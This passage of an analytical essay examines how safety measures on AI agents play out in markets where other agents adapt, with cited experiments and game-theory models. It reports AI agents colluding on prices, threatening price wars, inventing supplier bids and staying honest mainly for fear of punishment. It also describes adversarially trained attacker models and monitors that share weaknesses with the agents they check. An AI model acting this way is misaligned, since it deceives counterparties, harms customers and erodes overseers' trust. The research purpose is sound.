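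The agents' policies stayed fixed and the score covers the whole group, so the score is closer to a system effect than to an own effect. It doesn't separate the instructed agents' behaviour from the others' responses. One could separate the two by comparing uninstructed agents in groups with few instructed members and in groups with many, as the cholera researchers did with placebo recipients.

In 180 simulations, Fukui also tried to correct the problem by telling some agents to think as individuals. Those agents themselves became the main source of the group's pathology, and conformity in the groups stayed above 84%. A test that measured only bad reactions from their neighbours would have missed this harm.

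### Changing one sentence in the rules

In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) kept the agents the same and changed a rule of the game they played. Three agents each have private resources and decide how much to give to a common fund. The group succeeds if the fund reaches a target. If it falls short, the rule Chen changed determines which agents are eliminated. Chen ran 33,924 games with five versions of this rule, seven models and 228 combinations of resources and targets.

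Suppose the agents have 1, 5 and 6 units, the target is 10, and the rule eliminates the poorest agent. The two richer agents could reach the target together. But they could also keep all their units in the first round and let the poorest agent be eliminated. Some agents planned to give nothing so that a rival would stay the poorest.

The table gives the share of agents eliminated under each rule for two of the models. It also gives Chen's "gap" for Gemini 3 Pro, which compares that model with a simulated reference player.

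| If the fund falls short, the game eliminates | Gemini 3 Pro: agents eliminated | Gemini 3 Pro: gap from reference | Claude Haiku 4.5: agents eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end, then everyone | 41% | −6 points | 0% |
| One agent at random | 16% | −63 points | 21% |
| One agent chosen by vote | 18% | −7 points | 47% |
| The poorest agent | 48% | +44 points | 46% |
| The richest agent | 9% | −16 points | 58% |

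The gaps of −63 and +44 points compare Gemini 3 Pro with the reference player, so they don't measure the effect of changing the rule. The reference player cooperates but makes random mistakes, and some rules punish mistakes much more than others. Its unsafe rate is 79% when the game eliminates agents at random and 4% when it eliminates the poorest. Gemini 3 Pro therefore looks much better than the reference player under the first rule and much worse under the second. Switching from the first rule to the second raises the share of agents eliminated from 16% to 48%, an increase of 32 points, whereas the two gaps are 107 points apart.

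The best and worst rules still differ by 22 to 58 points, depending on the model. The ranking of the rules also changes from model to model. Eliminating the richest agent is the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5. Nobody in Chen's games could switch models, but developers often do, so rules that a marketplace chose by testing today's agents might backfire after an upgrade.

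Chen also tested whether naming a victim in the rule matters. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the targeted agent lost its place 81% of the time when the rule said who would bear the loss and 22% of the time when it didn't, although the payoffs were identical. But when the agents played repeatedly, they worked out the hidden rule by watching who disappeared, and the targeting returned. A one-round test would have made the anonymous wording look very effective. So even agents with fixed policies can take several rounds to show their full response.

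These games are small and artificial, and Chen ran only four to six for each combination of model, rule and resources. The averages over all 228 combinations are much more reliable than the result for any single combination.

### Pricing agents that keep notes

An agent that runs on an unchanged model can still revise its strategy if it keeps notes. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, had two agents, both running on DeepSeek-V3.1, set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. In each period, each agent saw recent prices, its own sales, and the plans it had written the period before.

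Garra compared two sets of instructions that both told the agents to maximise long-run profit. The first stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profits, while the second pointed out that a lower price can bring in more sales. Prices ended up above the one-round Nash equilibrium in 76% of 21 runs with the first set and in 29% with the second. Neither set told the agents to collude.

Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the agents' instructions reduced prices, but not to the equilibrium level. Charging the firms expected damages, which grow with the overcharge, brought prices close to that level even with the profit-protecting wording. Adding a participant to the market had the strongest effect.

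Unlike a fine, a warning in an agent's instructions is something the firm can delete. Pairs of agents with the profit-protecting wording also earned more, so their owners would have a reason to keep it. In Garra's experiment, the agents could rewrite their notes but the instructions were fixed, so the warning may look more effective than it would be in practice.

Garra also describes an earlier experiment in which Fish and colleagues changed a single agent. They reset finished simulations to an earlier point, replaced one agent's notes with text about the need to avoid a price war, and reran them from there. Prices were significantly higher than in the original runs. This is a nearly ideal comparison of two potential outcomes because both versions share the same history up to the change, and the rival can respond afterwards.

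### What happened when Anthropic removed the training

Claude formed cartels and made threats in Vending-Bench Arena after training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic confirms that this training contributed to dishonesty in the previous model, Opus 4.7, and that it left the training out of Opus 4.8.

The card reports results from Vending-Bench 2, in which a single agent runs a simulated business for a year, starting with $500. Claude's conduct improved, but it became worse at running the business.

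| Effort setting | Opus 4.7, with the training | Opus 4.8, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |

Andon Labs, which makes the benchmark, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, Opus 4.8 spent more than $9,000 on a worthless "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 lost to both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

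Andon Labs found no more lies about refunds or attempts to control a rival's prices through its supplies. But Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and frequently threatened a price war against agents that broke the agreement. In one run, it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, then went ahead and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Anderson's claim that the bad behaviour disappeared once the training was gone is therefore too strong.

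When Opus 4.8 did turn down a chance to cheat, its reasoning usually mentioned the risk of punishment. The reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, more often mentioned ethics. Good behaviour that depends on the risk of punishment could disappear in a market with weaker enforcement, even if nobody changes the model.

The two releases differ in many ways, so the training may not explain the whole difference. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 did especially badly at the Max setting because it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, ran out of room more often, and had to replace its memories with summaries. The figures fit this explanation, since the gap between the models is about $7,900 at Max but only $2,200 at High.

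The problem came back in later models. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier, deceptive models. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers. Anthropic had written in May that it was working on training to improve Claude's business skills and keep it honest.

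Anthropic, the treated agent's developer, adapted by changing its model in response to what it saw, but nobody retrained GPT-5.5 or the simulated scammers to exploit a more trusting Claude. Real scammers would look for the easiest victim, so an agent like Opus 4.8 would probably lose more over time than it did in these tests.

### Attackers and defenders that train against each other

In some experiments both sides do learn. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small model, as an attacker and a defender. The attacker learned to write tasks that lead an AI agent to act unsafely, and the defender learned to do the legitimate part of each task and ignore the rest. They compared this with training the defender against an attacker that never changed. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on two standard tests.

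| How the defender trained | Agent-SafetyBench | MCP Security Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 49.1% | 60.4% |
| Against a fixed attacker | 31.0% | 38.6% |
| Against an attacker that kept learning | 22.9% | 32.9% |
| The same, with more weight on tasks where the defender's results varied | 17.8% | 31.3% |

The two middle rows are the fair comparison because they differ only in whether the attacker learned. The defender trained against an attacker that kept learning did better by 8 points on one test and 6 on the other. These results show that adaptation is useful in training, but both tests use fixed sets of attacks, so they don't measure how well the defender holds up against attackers that adapt to it later.

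Wang and colleagues took attackers and defenders from different stages of training and tested them against each other on 100 new starting points. The first attacker succeeded against the untrained defender 55.8% of the time. The final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the untrained defender and 49.8% against the final defender.

How much the defender's training seems to have achieved depends on the comparison. Against the final attacker, it cut the attacker's success rate by 43 percentage points. But the rate fell by only 6 points from the start of training to the end, while both sides were learning.

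The 6-point fall comes from a before-and-after comparison, and it may not equal the effect after adaptation, because the attacker might have improved even if the defender had never trained. Measuring the effect after adaptation requires comparing the final defender with an untrained one, each facing an attacker that has adapted to it. The missing number is how often an attacker trained only against the untrained defender would succeed against that defender. If that rate is also around 93%, the effect after adaptation is about 43 points, far more than the 6-point fall suggests. If it is near 56%, the effect is about 6 points. There is no sign that either side had finished improving, so none of these figures describes an equilibrium.

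Attackers who adapt generally succeed more often than those who don't, including against systems they didn't train on, so tests against fixed attacks usually overstate how well a defence works.

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word "co-evolution", but to describe two parts of the defence learning together, while no opponent learns. One part is a set of written rules, permissions and remembered lessons, which the system updates after every task. The other is a guard, a separate model that judges whether an action is risky. The agent doing the tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, stays the same.

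Of 1,024 tasks, 28.4% ended in an unsafe outcome when both parts of the defence were fixed. The share fell to 18.0% when the written rules could change and to 14.0% when the guard learned too. The agent completed more of its tasks, 76% compared with 44%, so the defence didn't become safer simply by blocking everything.

The tasks came from existing benchmarks in a fixed order, and nobody rewrote the later ones in response to the improved defence. The marketplace equivalent would be A's developer improving the safety measure every day while dishonest clients kept sending the same requests. This is a good way to learn about a stable environment, but 14.0% could be too low a forecast if clients also learn from their failures.

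### Pricing agents that learn by trial and error

Among AI agents that adapt to each other, economists have studied simple pricing programs the longest. Many use Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price is likely to be in each situation and updates it after every sale. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that two such programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Each program seems to have learned that a price cut brings retaliation. High prices last if a program gains no more from undercutting its rival than it later loses from the retaliation.

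Researchers usually look for these punishments by forcing one trained program to cut its price and watching how the other responds. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that the rival punished the cut for one period, after which both prices gradually climbed back. The rival reacted throughout with the policy it had already learned, so the test doesn't show what it would learn if the first program kept its price low for good.

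Researchers disagree about whether this pattern is punishment. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) suggests that the programs may only have learned to return to their usual price after any disturbance. In its experiments, they handled a forced price cut but not a forced increase, which a program that had fully learned to collude should also have handled. If this is right, a competitor could easily exploit such programs, and their high prices might not last if one did.

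Pairing the programs with new partners is a more revealing change. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reasons that if each program has learned a collusive strategy of its own, high prices should survive when it meets a program from another pair, but if the two programs have only learned to fit each other, coordination should collapse. In the experiments by Calvano and colleagues, programs with new partners did coordinate again, but only after tens of thousands of further periods, and even 20,000 periods would take more than two years if prices were set hourly.

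A regulator who broke up a colluding pair and measured prices the next month might therefore report a success that later disappears. The same problem arises in the tuition model, where a test on myopic students finds a large rise in enrolment that doesn't last.

*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) found that agents that always met the same partner learned to charge more than agents that moved between several. A marketplace that decides who deals with whom could therefore keep prices down by rotating partners, but this isn't possible for two petrol stations on the same street, which always face each other. The agents learned under each arrangement, so the difference in prices includes their adaptation to one another. But the experiment changed the whole market, so it doesn't show what would happen if only one agent changed.

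Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, changed how the programs learn. They subtracted a penalty for retaliation from each reward:

reward = profit − λ × TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much a program's pricing after its rival undercuts it differs from its pricing after its rival cooperates. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each price. Suppose a program chooses between a high and a low price, and sets the low one 90% of the time after being undercut but only 10% of the time after its rival cooperates. Then TV is ½(0.8 + 0.8), or 0.8. A program that ignores what its rival did has a TV of zero and incurs no penalty. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

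Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, with two programs and a large enough λ, collusion that depends on threats can't be a stable end point of learning, but they don't prove that learning always reaches a stable end point. In their simulations, the method, which also nudges the programs towards competitive beliefs, substantially reduced collusion both when firms chose prices and when they chose quantities.

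The effect of a safety measure like this penalty could depend on who adopts it. If only one of two firms adopted it, the penalty would discourage that firm's program from responding to price cuts, and the rival could learn to undercut it without risk. Customers would benefit at first, but the firm that adopted the penalty would lose sales and might soon drop it.

Evidence from real markets suggests that the effect of pricing software depends on how many competitors adopt it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two firms competed, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. A study of single adopters would have found the software harmless. The firms chose whether to adopt it, so other differences between these places may explain part of the result. But a single adopter isn't always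 harmless. Brown and MacKay, in another study cited there, found that prices rise for all sellers when some have faster pricing technology than others.

An experiment to test the marketplace question would train two pricing programs together, permanently change one program's rule, and then retrain only the other. The price just after the change would show the effect under the rival's old policy, and the price after retraining would show the effect once the rival had adapted. The partner swaps are similar, but both programs keep learning, so the newcomer can also return to collusion. A safety measure is supposed to prevent the treated agent from returning to collusion.

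### Which findings involve adaptation

The table sorts the experiments by whose policy could change after the experimenter stepped in.

| Experiment | What the experimenter changed | Whose policy could change in response |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions in groups of ten | The share of agents with the instructions | Nobody's |
| Elimination game | A rule that applies to every agent | Nobody's |
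| Forced price cuts | One program's price, for one period | Nobody's |
| Pricing agents with notes | Instructions, fines or the number of sellers | Both agents', through their notes |
| Vending-Bench with and without the training | One model's training | Nobody's, apart from what agents noted during a run |
| Evolving rules and guard | Whether the defence could learn | The defence's own |
| Attacker and defender | Whether the attacker could learn | Both sides', during training |
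| New partners for pricing programs | Which program each one faced | Both programs' |

The first three rows show only interaction. They are evidence that a measure's effect depends on the language, the model and the rules around it, but they can't show whether that effect would grow or shrink once other developers responded. The Vending-Bench results have the same limit, even though Anthropic retrained Claude between releases.

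The last two rows are the most relevant to how other systems adapt. They come from experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model and with programs that consult a table of prices, both far simpler than the agents companies now deploy. The effects may differ in size for deployed agents. Those agents may also adapt faster than the pricing programs did, since an agent that can read about a rival's new policy doesn't need 20,000 periods to discover it.

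## Where does the distinction fail for agents that learn?

The formulas for A and B, like Maté's for any number of firms, compare the equilibrium without the safety measure to the equilibrium with it. They assume that the agents eventually stop adjusting, that there is only one point where they can stop, and that the links between them don't change along the way. Agents that learn can violate each of these assumptions. Usually some weaker kind of effect still has a definite value, though it takes longer to state.

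### Learning may never settle

In the case where B adds two harmful actions for every one that A drops (b = −2), suppose A responds more strongly than before, adding 0.6 harmful actions for each one that B adds (a = 0.6). The formula for the own effect gives −10/2.2, or about −4.5. But ab is now −1.2, so A's change no longer settles there if each agent responds in full to the other's last move. It runs −10, +2, −12.4, +4.9, −15.9, swinging around −4.5, with each swing 20% larger than the last.

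The swings can't grow forever, because no agent can take fewer than zero harmful actions. Suppose that before the measure A took 14 per round and B took 30. Once A has fallen to zero, B rises to 28 above its old level, which pushes A to 6.8 above its own. B then falls to 13.6 below its old level, A returns to zero, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. A tester who checked A in one round would find that the measure had removed all its harmful actions, but a check in the next round would show A taking about 50% more than before the measure.

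One reply is that real agents rarely jump all the way to their best response. Suppose B still responds in full, but A moves only a fraction λ of the way each round:

new A = (1 − λ) × old A + λ × (−10 + ab × old A)

Each round then multiplies the gap between A's change and −4.5 by 1 − 2.2λ, so the gap shrinks if λ is below 2/2.2, or about 0.91. Adjusting slightly more slowly is therefore enough for A's change to converge. At λ = 0.5, it goes from −10 to −4, then −4.6, then −4.5.

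It is not always enough. If ten agents like B all respond to A, and A responds to their total, λ has to be below 0.15. If ab is above 1, no value of λ works. Suppose a = 1.2 and b = 1, so that the agents imitate each other strongly. A's change goes from −10 to −22 to −36.4 and keeps growing until neither agent has any harmful actions left to drop. Slower steps only delay this. The formula gives +50, which has the wrong sign.

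*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) found a similar threshold in a model where several firms predict the same quantity, such as a share price, and their predictions move it. Learning settles if the firms adjust in small enough steps. But for any fixed step size, learning can become chaotic once the firms' combined influence is large enough, and adding firms can be enough to cause this. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until nobody can forecast the state far ahead.

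Step size matters even in games with only two players and two options each. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that learning in these games never settles if the best responses form a cycle and the players learn fast enough. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) also lists cycles and chaos in models of congestion and automated bidding.

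### Cycles that a safety measure can stop

Game theorists have known about such cycles since 1964, when Lloyd Shapley studied players who each choose the best response to the other's past play. In a game much like rock-paper-scissors, their play spirals away from the only Nash equilibrium and ends up repeating six pairs of moves. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) analyses this game and a later one by Jordan, which has three players with two options each.

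Jordan's game fits the marketplace well. Suppose agents A, B and C can each be strict or lenient with dishonest clients. A does best by matching B, B by matching C, and C by differing from A. If all three start strict, C turns lenient, B follows C, and A follows B. Now that A is lenient, C turns strict, B and A follow in turn, and the cycle starts again.

If each of the six steps lasts equally long, an average of 1.5 agents are strict at any time. If a safety measure then makes A permanently strict, C settles on being lenient, B does the same, and the cycle stops with only A strict. The measure has lowered the average from 1.5 to 1. But a before-and-after comparison that happened to start when all three were lenient would show an improvement.

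Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle of this kind is stable whenever no player can gain by a move that leads out of it. The exact payoffs don't matter, so small changes to them won't make the cycle disappear. They also cite a result by Kleinberg and colleagues that players in one version of Jordan's game can earn far more on the cycle than at the equilibrium. Someone who used the equilibrium as an approximation could therefore be badly wrong about average payoffs as well as about how play changes over time.

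A better learning rule may not solve this problem. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that for some games, no rule in a very broad class leads to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) points out that the proof depends on a demanding definition of convergence and on rather unusual games, so the theorem is weaker than it sounds. But it also reports that after seven decades of trying, nobody has found a practical rule that works in every game.

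Language models follow none of these textbook rules, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives the most optimistic argument. It proves that agents which learn to predict their opponents and respond well to those predictions will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, and argues that reasoning models can do this without further training. The proof covers infinitely repeated games, but developers replace their models every few months, so models may be replaced before their play gets close to equilibrium.

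In experiments, language models often don't converge to the Nash equilibrium. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested them in one game where they shared a network's capacity and another where they chose how much to produce. Given several rounds, they tended to cooperate instead, though the results depended on the prompt and the model.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play four simple games for ten rounds. When the agents couldn't communicate, 91.5% of those running on Qwen 2.5 7B and 83.2% of those running on Granite 3.3 8B switched their choice every round. An agent choosing at random would switch at most half the time on average. The models switched every round even in a game where one choice is better whatever the partner does, so they weren't cycling through best responses.

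When the agents could exchange a one-sentence message before each round, the average switching rate across four models fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. Ten rounds are too few to tell whether the switching would have lasted, and these models are far weaker than current ones. Still, the experiment gives testers a reason not to rely on totals alone. Across many pairs, the share of agents making each choice can stay constant while every agent keeps switching, so a tester who looked only at the share would wrongly conclude that the market had settled.

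### What an average can replace

Behavior that cycles never reaches a final state, but it may still have an average. In the repeating case where A swings between zero harmful actions and 6.8 above its old level, A's change averages −3.6 per round, and the combined change for both agents averages +3.6. The formulas give −4.5 and +4.5. Both the averages and the formulas show the measure making this marketplace more dangerous, and the averages could be observed in practice.

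For one large family of learners, theory says something about such averages without any assumption that play settles. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret shrinks towards zero, so that in the long run it does at least as well as any single fixed action would have done against the moves the others made. If all agents learn this way, the record of their joint play approaches what game theorists call a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which, for every agent and every fixed alternative x:

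average payoff from (own action, others' actions) ≥ average payoff from (x, others' actions)

Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, and so do many patterns in which the agents never stop changing their actions. Suppose two agents each choose between two groups of customers every day. An agent earns 1 if it has a group to itself and 0 if both choose the same group. If they swap groups every day, each earns 1 a day. An agent that stayed with one group while the other kept swapping would earn an average of 0.5 a day, so neither has any regret.

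Now suppose both agents toss coins instead, which is also a Nash equilibrium. Each agent still serves each group half the time, so its individual record looks the same as before, but the two collide on half the days and earn only 0.5. A tester who wants to measure the average effect of a safety measure therefore needs to record the agents' joint actions.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, argues that the no-regret assumption can be as useful for studying algorithms as the rationality assumption has been for studying people in economics. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, showed how to infer what advertisers think a click is worth from their bids, assuming only that they learn without regret. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) tested this approach on a controlled auction and found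 that its estimates were at least as accurate as those that assumed equilibrium.

A weaker assumption gives a less precise answer. A game can have many coarse correlated equilibria, so the theory often gives a range of average effects, and the average may keep drifting within that range. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite a proof that, in a common class of two-player games, the averages never converge if the players respond to each other's past play and get caught in a cycle of more than four steps.

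Regret has the same weakness as a recording, because it holds the other agents' moves fixed. A no-regret learner therefore ends up defecting in nearly every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent that cooperates because its partner would otherwise retaliate has high regret. The theorem does not cover such agents, which may well include language models that cooperate in repeated games.

### Models that change their own data

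The same problem arises in a different form when a developer retrains a model on recent data, because the current model changes how people behave and the next one learns from the changed behaviour. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, calls a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use gives the same model. A model can be stable in this sense even if the people around it are not playing a Nash equilibrium of any game.

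One of their examples shows how retraining can fail to reach such a point. In marketplace terms, suppose B's developer forecasts the probability that dishonest clients will target B next month. If the forecast is above one half, the developer switches on strict checks and no dishonest clients come. Otherwise the checks stay off and the clients come, so no single forecast is stable. If the developer first forecasts 1, the month is quiet. After retraining on that month, the developer forecasts 0, the clients arrive, and the next forecast is 1 again.

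Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the feedback between the model and its data is weak enough. The strength of this feedback is roughly how far the data move when the model changes, multiplied by how far the best model moves when the data change. If the product is below 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the last. A and B are stable for the same reason when ab lies between −1 and 1.

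Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, found a way to avoid this condition. If B's developer starts from a forecast of 1 and retrains on all the months so far instead of only the latest, the later forecasts are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and 1/2, and they approach one half. Their theorem applies to any no-regret learner and concerns the mixture that chooses at random among all the models the learner has used. On the data that this mixture brings about, no single model would have predicted better than the mixture by more than the learner's average regret.

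This result holds however people respond to the model. Farina and Perdomo extend it to several learners who influence the same data, and to data that depend on every model used so far. It is therefore one of the few results general enough to apply to a market where many developers keep retraining their models.

But this result covers only the models, and harm can keep cycling even when a model is stable. In the example, the forecast settles near one half while the checks keep switching on and off and dishonest clients keep arriving in about half of all months. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) adds that a stable model need not be the best one available once the developer accounts for its model's influence on the data. Harm might also be high even when a stable model predicts it very accurately.

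*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives another reason to expect retraining to settle. If what the model predicts depends at least slightly on something the model can't influence, such as the true quality of a product, suitably constrained retraining converges on that part, even when the model's own influence is much larger. The dishonest clients are a hard case because their behaviour depends only on the forecast, whereas real clients presumably have some reasons of their own.

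### Several equilibria, several effects

Even agents that settle may have more than one equilibrium to settle into, and the effect of a measure is then a set of numbers. In the hiring game of Hammond and colleagues, the worker and the firm have three kinds of equilibrium. Suppose someone forces every worker to go to university without the firm knowing. The table is derived from the game's payoffs.

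| Equilibrium before the change | Worker's payoff before | Worker's payoff after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes; the firm hires everyone | 5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | −6.5 to −1.5 |
| Half of the hard workers go; the firm hires every graduate and 80% of the others | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Everyone goes; the firm hires every graduate | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The top row contains a range because, as in the lottery example, the firm could have any rule for graduates. The people, payoffs and intervention are the same in all three rows, yet the effect can be zero or larger than everything the worker had.

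Hammond and colleagues suggest reporting the limits of such a set, attaching probabilities to its equilibria, or asking what is true in all of them. Here, compulsory university doesn't help the average worker in any equilibrium. A regulator could act on this result without knowing which equilibrium the market is in. If A's safety measure lowered total harm in some equilibria and raised it in others, the regulator would need more information.

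The problem is harder when everyone knows about the intervention and can choose again, because the agents might then move to a different equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues describe two ways to handle what the old equilibrium implies about the new one. The simpler is to ignore the old equilibrium and consider every equilibrium of the changed game. The other is to keep each decision rule that the intervention couldn't have affected and recalculate only the rest. They mostly use the first, although it can discard useful information.

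Menzel treats the process by which agents reach a particular equilibrium as part of the economy, and states every effect as conditional on that process. For small changes, Menzel also considers only the new equilibrium closest to the old one. This seems reasonable if A's training slightly changes B's sales, but it doesn't help when a measure is large enough to push a group past a tipping point, as in Menzel's school example, where smoking collapsed once smokers lost their majority.

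Treating more agents can also change which equilibrium a population reaches. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, study agents who meet at random and each choose between two actions, here called bold and cautious. Two bold agents get 4 each, and two cautious agents get 2 each. When a bold agent meets a cautious one, the bold agent gets 0 and the cautious agent gets 3. The game has an equilibrium where everyone is bold and another where everyone is cautious.

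An agent that cares only about its average payoff chooses the bold action when more than two-thirds of the population is bold. Agents revise their choices one at a time and occasionally make a mistake. With 100 agents, it takes 34 mistakes to move an all-bold population to caution and 67 to move it back. If mistakes are rare, the population is therefore cautious nearly all the time, although everyone would prefer that all were bold.

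The treatment makes some agents risk-seeking, so they become bold as soon as three agents in the population are bold. The long-run results follow from the formulas in the paper.

| Agents treated, out of 100 | Long-run outcome | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone is cautious | 2.00 |
| 10 | Treated agents are bold, the others cautious | 1.93 |
| 30 | Treated agents are bold, the others cautious | 1.97 |
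| 34 or more | Everyone is bold | 4.00 |

A trial on one agent would show no long-run effect. A trial on 10 or 30 would show that the treatment does harm, and a planner might reasonably abandon it, even though treating a few more agents would double the average payoff. Extrapolating from the smaller trials could not predict this gain.

Mohammadi and colleagues give no guarantee about how long the outcome in the last row takes to arrive. With 34 agents treated, the other 66 stay cautious until 33 of them are bold by mistake at the same time. If each agent makes mistakes 1% of the time, this practically never happens, and the average payoff stays at about 2.01. A planner who wanted to see the benefit would have to treat 67 agents, because the rest would then follow without needing any mistakes.

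### How long is "after adaptation"?

The long-run effect can thus differ greatly from the effect within anyone's lifetime. For AI agents, it is also hard to say when adaptation begins. Suppose B runs on an unchanged model and reads a file of its last 100 sales before every decision. The same behavior counts as only reacting if we treat the file as something B observes, and as adapting with every sale if we treat the file as part of B's policy.

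*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) deals with this by treating each deployment of a language model as a separate learning rule. The rule depends on the agent's memory and interface as well as the model. Unlike Q-learning, it cannot be written as a short formula, so it has to be observed in operation.

Such agents may also learn something different from what game theory assumes. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) had language models play a repeated game in which players contribute to a common fund. Showing them more of the game's history improved their play when the history contained a clear trend, but most of the advantage disappeared without the trend. The models seemed to be extrapolating the trend instead of working out what the other players believed. If that is typical, B might overreact while A's refusals are still increasing and change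 course again when they level off, even though B's model and instructions stay the same.

Some kinds of response take much longer than others. An agent can respond to a message in seconds, and its notes may change what it does the next day. Its developer takes weeks or months to retrain it. An even slower response occurs when accounts of what the agents did become training data for their successors. Anderson thinks the attack on Hugging Face will almost certainly appear in future training data but doesn't expect this one incident to have a large effect.

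The effect is therefore definite only if we specify when it is measured. Let Y(t) be the number of harmful actions in week t. The effect at week t is Y(t) with the measure minus Y(t) without it, where both histories start from the same point and everyone is free to respond in both. This effect is defined even if behavior never settles. For example, the diverging pair has an own effect of −12.4 in its third round.

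Suppose the measure reduces harmful actions in the marketplace by 10 a week for 4 weeks. Refused clients then find B, and the reduction shrinks to 4 a week for the next 8 weeks. After that, B's developer retrains B, and the marketplace has 5 more harmful actions a week than it would have had without the measure.

| Weeks since the start | Change in that week | Total change so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 fewer | 40 fewer |
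| 12 | 4 fewer | 72 fewer |
| 26 | 5 more | 2 fewer |
| 52 | 5 more | 128 more |

A report at three months would show a clear success and the same report at a year would show a failure, though both would be accurate. The weekly change and the running total can also have opposite signs, as they do at 26 weeks, so anyone reporting the effect has to say which one they mean.

Toulis and Parkes (2015), in *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory*, make the same argument about experiments in online advertising. If an auction company tests a new pricing rule, its revenue in the first days reflects bids that advertisers chose under the old rule. Toulis and Parkes define the long-term effect as the effect after advertisers have had time to adapt, and they argue that it is the better guide to the rule's value.

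Choosing a date doesn't remove every difficulty. If the agents' behavior cycles, the effect may change sign from one week to the next, so an average over several weeks is more useful than a single value. If their behavior is chaotic, two marketplaces that differ only slightly in their clients could be in very different states by week 26, and only an average over many possible histories has much meaning. The period studied may also need to begin before the safety measure does, because B's developer can start retraining on the day A's developer announces its plans, just as students who foresee lower graduate pay respond before it falls.

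### Agents that share a model

Holding B fixed while A changes requires a way to change A alone. Companies often build many agents on the same underlying model. If A and B share a model and its developer trains the safety measure into it, both agents get the measure. In the market, either both agents will then have the measure or neither will, so the case of A with the measure and B as before won't occur.

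A tester can still create that combination in a laboratory by running B on the old version of the model. The result may help explain where the total effect comes from, but it doesn't forecast that effect. To forecast it, it makes sense to use the model as the unit of treatment and compare a market where all its copies have the measure with one where none do. This problem doesn't arise with a filter that A's developer puts in front of A alone.

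Sharing a model can also reduce the amount of harm that moves from A to B. Suppose each agent lets through 1% of cleverly disguised requests. If they run on different models with unrelated weaknesses, a client who tries both gets through 1.99% of the time. If they have exactly the same weaknesses, B blocks every request that A blocks, so the figure stays at 1%.

Shared weaknesses are much worse when one agent is supposed to check the other. If B reviews everything A does and each alone misses 1% of bad requests, a bad request gets past both 0.01% of the time when their weaknesses are unrelated and 1% of the time when they are identical. Real pairs of models presumably lie somewhere in between. Anderson recommends that monitors be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different model families.

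Anderson worries that when one copy of a model misbehaves in a certain situation, other copies are likely to do the same. This could happen because agents pass ideas to each other, or because they all read the same web page or work on the same codebase and something in it triggers the misbehaviour. In the second case, the agents may never have interacted, but a researcher who saw two of them misbehave could easily conclude that one had influenced the other. Similarly, a shared labour market can make neighbouring districts seem to affect each other.

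Agents on different models may still share training data. If A's refusals, or articles about them, end up in the text used to train the next model from B's developer, the measure reaches B months later, even though nobody decided to copy it. B counts as untreated only until then. Stating a date also helps here, because a tester can say that the effect at three months excludes this route and the effect at two years includes it.

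### Measures that change who deals with whom

Maté assumes a fixed network. This is plausible for factories, which rarely move when a competitor gets a subsidy, but much less plausible for software agents, which can find a new partner in seconds. Software may also choose the partners. Farina and Perdomo give the example of professional networking sites, whose recommendations influence who meets whom and therefore which links form later.

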